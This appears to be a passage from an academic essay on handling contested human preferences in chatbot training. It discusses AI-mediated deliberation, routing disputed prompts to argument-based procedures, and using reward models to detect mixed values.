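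Real groups also need help producing the arguments. Halpern and colleagues describe a growing line of work that uses AI to help groups deliberate and find common ground, including a mediator called the Habermas machine. Such tools could supply the first stage of this design, but their success at finding statements people endorse would not show that a formal graph improves the later vote.

### Keeping argument for contested cases

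A chatbot developer could also train on comparisons for ordinary prompts and send prompts on which people seriously disagree to a slower procedure that uses arguments. Bao and colleagues propose a similar division without requiring formal argumentation. Their system would apply legal, safety and privacy constraints first and ask the user for missing information. If disagreement persisted, it could present several positions side by side or refer the question to a participatory decision.

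This requires a way to detect contested cases, and there is some evidence that this is possible. The reward model that predicts a range of scores can also be used to estimate how much of the variation in people's judgments is explained by an answer's visible features. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that these features explained 89% of the variation when the data covered only helpfulness and 77% when it covered only harmlessness, but 53% when it mixed the two. A developer could therefore detect that a single score combined conflicting values without knowing in advance what the conflict was.

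The pilot by Bao and colleagues suggests that current models rarely deal with such conflicts well unaided, but it does not test whether an argument graph would do better. To find out, researchers could have the same people decide the same contested cases by vote and with a VAF. They could ask participants to predict each procedure's outcome beforehand and to say afterwards whether they accepted the reasons given for it.
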